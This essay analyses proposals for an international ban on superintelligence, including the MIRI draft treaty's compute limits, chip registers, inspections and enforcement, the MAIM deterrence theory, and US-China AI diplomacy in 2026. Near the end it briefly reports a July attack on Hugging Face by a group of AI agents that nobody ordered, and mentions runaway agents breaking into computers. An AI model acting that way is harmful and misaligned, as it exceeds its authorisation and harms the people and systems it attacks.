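A government that gives itself an 80% chance of winning should race only if the risk of extinction is below about 6%. If its chance of winning is 50%, it should prefer the treaty at any level of risk. The 6% limit assumes that extinction is 10 times worse than losing the race, and that figure is invented. If extinction is 1,000 times worse, the limit falls to 0.06%.

All of this assumes that the other side keeps the treaty. If it would secretly carry on, stopping leaves the danger in place and gives up the chance of winning. Stopping is then worse than racing however large the risk, unless racing itself makes the system more dangerous, for example by leaving less time for safety work. People who want to race therefore have to believe either that they would probably win and could control what they built, or that their rival would carry on whatever they did. To favor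 a treaty, someone has to believe that inspectors could catch a cheat, and that either the danger is substantial or their own side's chance of winning is no better than even.

### What the bills ask of diplomats

The Sanders-Casar bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office lists the means as international agreements, coordination with allies, and policies "such as export controls".

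A president could largely ignore this part of the bill, because the Constitution leaves negotiation to the president and courts rarely interfere. A treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, which is 67 votes if every senator takes part, and the Democrats will have 56. Congress can instead approve an agreement by simple majorities in both chambers, as it did in 1972 for one of the first limits on Soviet and American missiles.

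Export controls don't need a foreign government's consent, but they do need a president who wants to use them. By May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. Even if each chip did only a seventh of the work of an H100, together they could complete four simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's March 2026 bill in the U.S. Senate, includes a tougher rule that would restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws to protect workers and humanity from AI. Hardly any country has such laws, so the rule would put heavy pressure on other governments to pass them. It would also restrict exports to close allies, which the United States would need in a coalition against other countries.

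ControlAI's draft would require more of British ministers. The home secretary "must seek" a worldwide ban with inspections and measures to persuade countries that stay out to join. Britain would have to host or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. The government would also have to report to Parliament every year and set out its negotiating aims in the first report.

The draft has odd gaps for a plan that depends on the rest of the world. It requires talks with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but lets the home secretary decide whether to talk to China. It doesn't specify how Britain would put pressure on other countries, and it has no clause on export controls. It also puts the home secretary in charge of negotiations, although the Foreign Office normally negotiates treaties.

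The draft would usefully require ministers to produce, within six months, a plan for what to do if someone abroad were about to build superintelligence or had already built it. The plan would cover the armed forces and the intelligence services, and officials would have to rehearse it every six months.

### The fullest draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides the text of an agreement, which neither bill contains, in 15 articles with a commentary. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published it in November 2025. They estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months, and that a pause by only the United States and China might gain a couple of years, so they want every country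 to join.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would rarely need to apply this definition, because the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without permission is trying to build such a system.

#### Limits on training

The limits are much stricter than those in the Sanders-Casar bill, which starts at 10^25 FLOP.

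| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty | Time to reach the upper limit on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | About a week |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | About two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | No upper limit |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | No upper limit |

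People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit. To train a medium-sized model, a developer would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre.

The proposed compute limit is low enough that training DeepSeek-V3 would already be illegal. The limit is low because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable model. The proposal assumes that algorithms improve threefold each year, so a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2027 could produce a model that would have required about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2025. If negotiations dragged on, the governments might need a lower limit by the time they signed.

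#### Finding and registering the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and put it in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists but many universities and small companies. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Governments would record the chips' types, locations and serial numbers, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

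Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is probably the most practical part of the treaty, because only a few companies control key steps in the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

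Taiwan's status is a diplomatic problem, since China claims the island and would not want it to sign as a state. The drafters cite as a workable precedent Taiwan's arrangement with the United States, under which it admits nuclear inspectors without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

#### Restrictions on research

Limits on chips would fail if scientists kept finding ways to do the same work with fewer chips. The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on a specific application, such as reading medical scans, would stay legal.

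Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as they did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

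A ban on publishing new training methods would be the hardest limit to defend in a free country, and it would certainly end up in court. The closest American precedent is a law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Its constitutionality is still unsettled because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb.

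#### Who would be in charge

An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would decide by consensus, so either country could block any decision. A technical body under a director-general would run the inspections. It could also tighten the limits immediately if waiting were dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council agreed to it.

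Letting the two governments amend the treaty without anyone else's vote reflects who has the most powerful AI, but other countries may dislike it. India or France, for example, would have to obey the new version or leave.

The council's veto would also seriously weaken challenge inspections. A country that suspected cheating could request one, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled the procedure, inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop them. Even with that rule, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because governments feared retaliation in kind. The AI treaty should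 at least bar the suspected country from voting on its own inspection.

#### What happens after a breach

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

If that failed, any member could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. It would have to try milder measures first unless there was no time, explain its aims publicly and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country couldn't escape by leaving the treaty, because it would have to give a year's notice, remove or disable its chips, and still face attack if it started again.

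China seems unlikely to promise in advance not to respond to an American strike on Shenzhen, and the United States seems equally unlikely to make such a promise to China. The legal basis for such strikes is also weak, because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which many governments accept only after an armed attack or when one is about to happen. Since the council works by consensus, a member that struck the wrong target could also veto the finding against it.

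### Which checks would work

To hide a training run, a cheat needs hidden chips. The number depends on how quickly the work has to finish:

chips needed = training computation / (speed of one chip × seconds available)

The drafters assume that an H100 can do about 10^15 useful operations a second with low-precision arithmetic, which is faster than the rate used earlier for Llama. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP that took a year would then need:

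10^26 / (10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3,200 chips

The drafters think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect agencies to struggle below 100. A secret project of 3,200 chips therefore has a fair chance of being discovered today. If algorithms improved threefold a year for three years, the same project would need only about 120 chips, which is why the treaty depends heavily on stopping research.

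Finding the chips is also easier than proving what they are doing.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | Available now | Small sites are easy to miss |
| Sales records and chip registers | Who owns which chips | Available once the law requires it | Smuggling and false records |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Whether declared chips are present or switched off | Available now | They don't reveal what a running chip is calculating |
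| Slow cables between chips | That the chips can run a model but can't easily train a large one | Simple to install | New training methods may need less communication |
| Repeating a sample of the work | Whether the owner described it honestly | Needs development | Inspectors would see valuable secrets |
| Security features built into chips | What a chip is doing, without a visit | Two to five years away | A government might defeat them |
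| Monitoring the work of finished models | Whether an AI is doing banned research | Needs development, and may prove impossible | It could expose users' private data |

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains how repeating the work could be done. The chips regularly save a copy of the model's weights during training. Inspectors later pick a stretch between two copies, run it again with the declared code and data, and compare the results. If a developer had lied about 5% of the stretches and inspectors repeated 60 chosen at random, the chance of missing every lie would be:

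0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

A small sample could catch a fairly small lie, as long as the developer had declared the chips. Rounding can make results differ slightly between runs, so inspectors also need a reliable way to tell these differences from faked results.

The estimate for security features comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), which found that weaker versions might be ready within months. The MIRI researchers saw little progress on such features in the following year. Until these features exist, a country would have to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres or switch off the chips.

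Delay would also make inspection harder. The treaty mainly tries to prevent the training of new models, which is fairly easy to recognise. If, before the treaty took effect, companies built a model that could do AI research by itself, inspectors would have to check what every copy was doing. In August 2025 the MIRI researchers didn't think existing models posed that problem. METR's findings on how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research make that assumption look much less safe.

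### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot do

Many people who want an AI treaty cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It is the best working example of international inspection, and it shows how much inspectors depend on governments.

A country declares its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors measure it, compare it with the records and seal it. The agency uses more than 1,400 cameras to monitor sites and has about 23,000 seals in place. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and check the cloths for particles of enriched uranium, which can reveal work that stopped years ago. In countries that have accepted an additional agreement, they can visit places the government never declared, sometimes with only a day's notice.

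Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can't force their way into a site, and they don't have spies. In the early 1990s, American satellite images helped them work out that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. They asked for a special inspection, and North Korea refused. The agency could only report the refusal to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China can each veto action. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite years of sanctions.

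Using force can also make inspection harder. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Within weeks, Iran stopped cooperating with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and inspectors could no longer account for its highly enriched uranium. A strike on a data centre might similarly destroy some of the chips and leave inspectors unable to account for the rest.

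An AI agency would have one advantage. Uranium ore occurs in many countries, but only a few factories can make the best chips. In most other respects its job would be harder:

- Weapons-grade uranium is physically different from reactor fuel, whereas a chip looks the same whether it is answering customers or training an illegal model.
- Nobody can copy a kilogram of uranium, but a thief can copy a model's weights in minutes.
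- Uranium leaves traces that last for years. A developer can erase the records of a training run in an afternoon.
- The amount of uranium in a bomb has not shrunk threefold every year.

The nuclear treaty has also survived some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons anyway. The MIRI researchers believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so an AI treaty that worked only as well as the nuclear one would not meet their standard. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller could still consider such a treaty a great success.

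### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states can restrain one another without a treaty. Its three American authors are Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta. They argue that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to build a system that could dominate it. Because every government knows this, they say, none has much to gain from trying.

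They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would start by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could secretly corrupt a training run, then attack the power supply or the cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. The authors think this already describes the world and that governments should make the situation more stable. They want states to agree on which attack would follow which provocation, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also propose keeping AI chips away from terrorists and hostile states, and making more of them in the United States.

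The idea avoids the main problem of the MIRI treaty, because it doesn't require governments to trust each other or sign anything. But nuclear deterrence worked partly because both sides could see a missile launch and could be almost certain of hitting back. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of noticing a secret AI project in time and a 70% chance of stopping it. The chance of doing both is:

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

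A government that thought it had a 50% chance of getting away with breaking the limits might take the risk, especially if it thought superintelligence would let it win everything.

Jason Ross Arnold made the first half of this criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A new algorithm could put a country ahead without any change a spy would notice, and a nervous government might attack a harmless project. A defender of the theory could answer that AI companies are easy to spy on because they employ thousands of people and have poor security records.

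Sabotage might also delay a project only briefly. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, and Iran later installed many more. A developer with copies of its model's weights in several places could restart within days of a cyberattack.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, were more worried about war. They questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because Cold War governments threatened to retaliate if attacked, whereas this theory asks governments to attack a country that has not attacked anyone. That country might then retaliate against more than data centres.

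A government could also mistake who was behind an attack. Nobody ordered the July attack on Hugging Face by a group of agents, but if a similar group had broken into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could easily have taken it for American sabotage.

David Abecassis, one of the treaty's drafters, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence could work only if clear limits were set well before the danger point. A state would need to know which actions would bring an attack, and its rivals would need to be able to check whether it had taken them. Once governments agreed on those limits and allowed checks, they would have most of a treaty. The MIRI draft relies on sabotage as its last resort, so the two plans differ mainly over whether inspections and rules should come first.

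### Where governments stand

Governments are far from adopting either plan. AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the French and Finnish presidents asked for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

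Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed these calls but wanted action each country could take by itself. He runs the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2025 open letter. Among other measures, he proposed that countries shut out AI companies that fail basic safety requirements. This could work across borders without a treaty, because the European Union, for example, can already order a dangerous model off its market. The threat of exclusion would put much less pressure on a company that expected superintelligence to be worth more than its European sales.

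On 25 September, three days after Trump rejected global control of AI, he and Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington with plans for a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name again uses "super intelligence" to mean any AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

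*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House promised the next exchange by November. The two sides had agreed only to exchange views, not to negotiate limits. The leaders have another chance to discuss AI in mid-December, when Trump hosts the G20 summit, which Xi plans to attend.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the United States and China can agree to. In remarks reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze would keep China behind and prevent the United States from extending its lead, so neither has much reason to accept one.

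The incident channel could still become useful. A government could use it to explain that a swarm of runaway agents was not an attack. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and they signed their first limits on missiles the following year. The MIRI researchers also list hotlines among the first steps towards their treaty.

The two governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would qualify under Triolo's example but probably not under Chan's.

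Triolo also pointed out that neither government can warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard about. Each would first need to require companies at home to report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would create such a requirement in the United States, with a 72-hour deadline. But agents can do a great deal in 72 hours, so incidents that cross a border would need a much shorter deadline.
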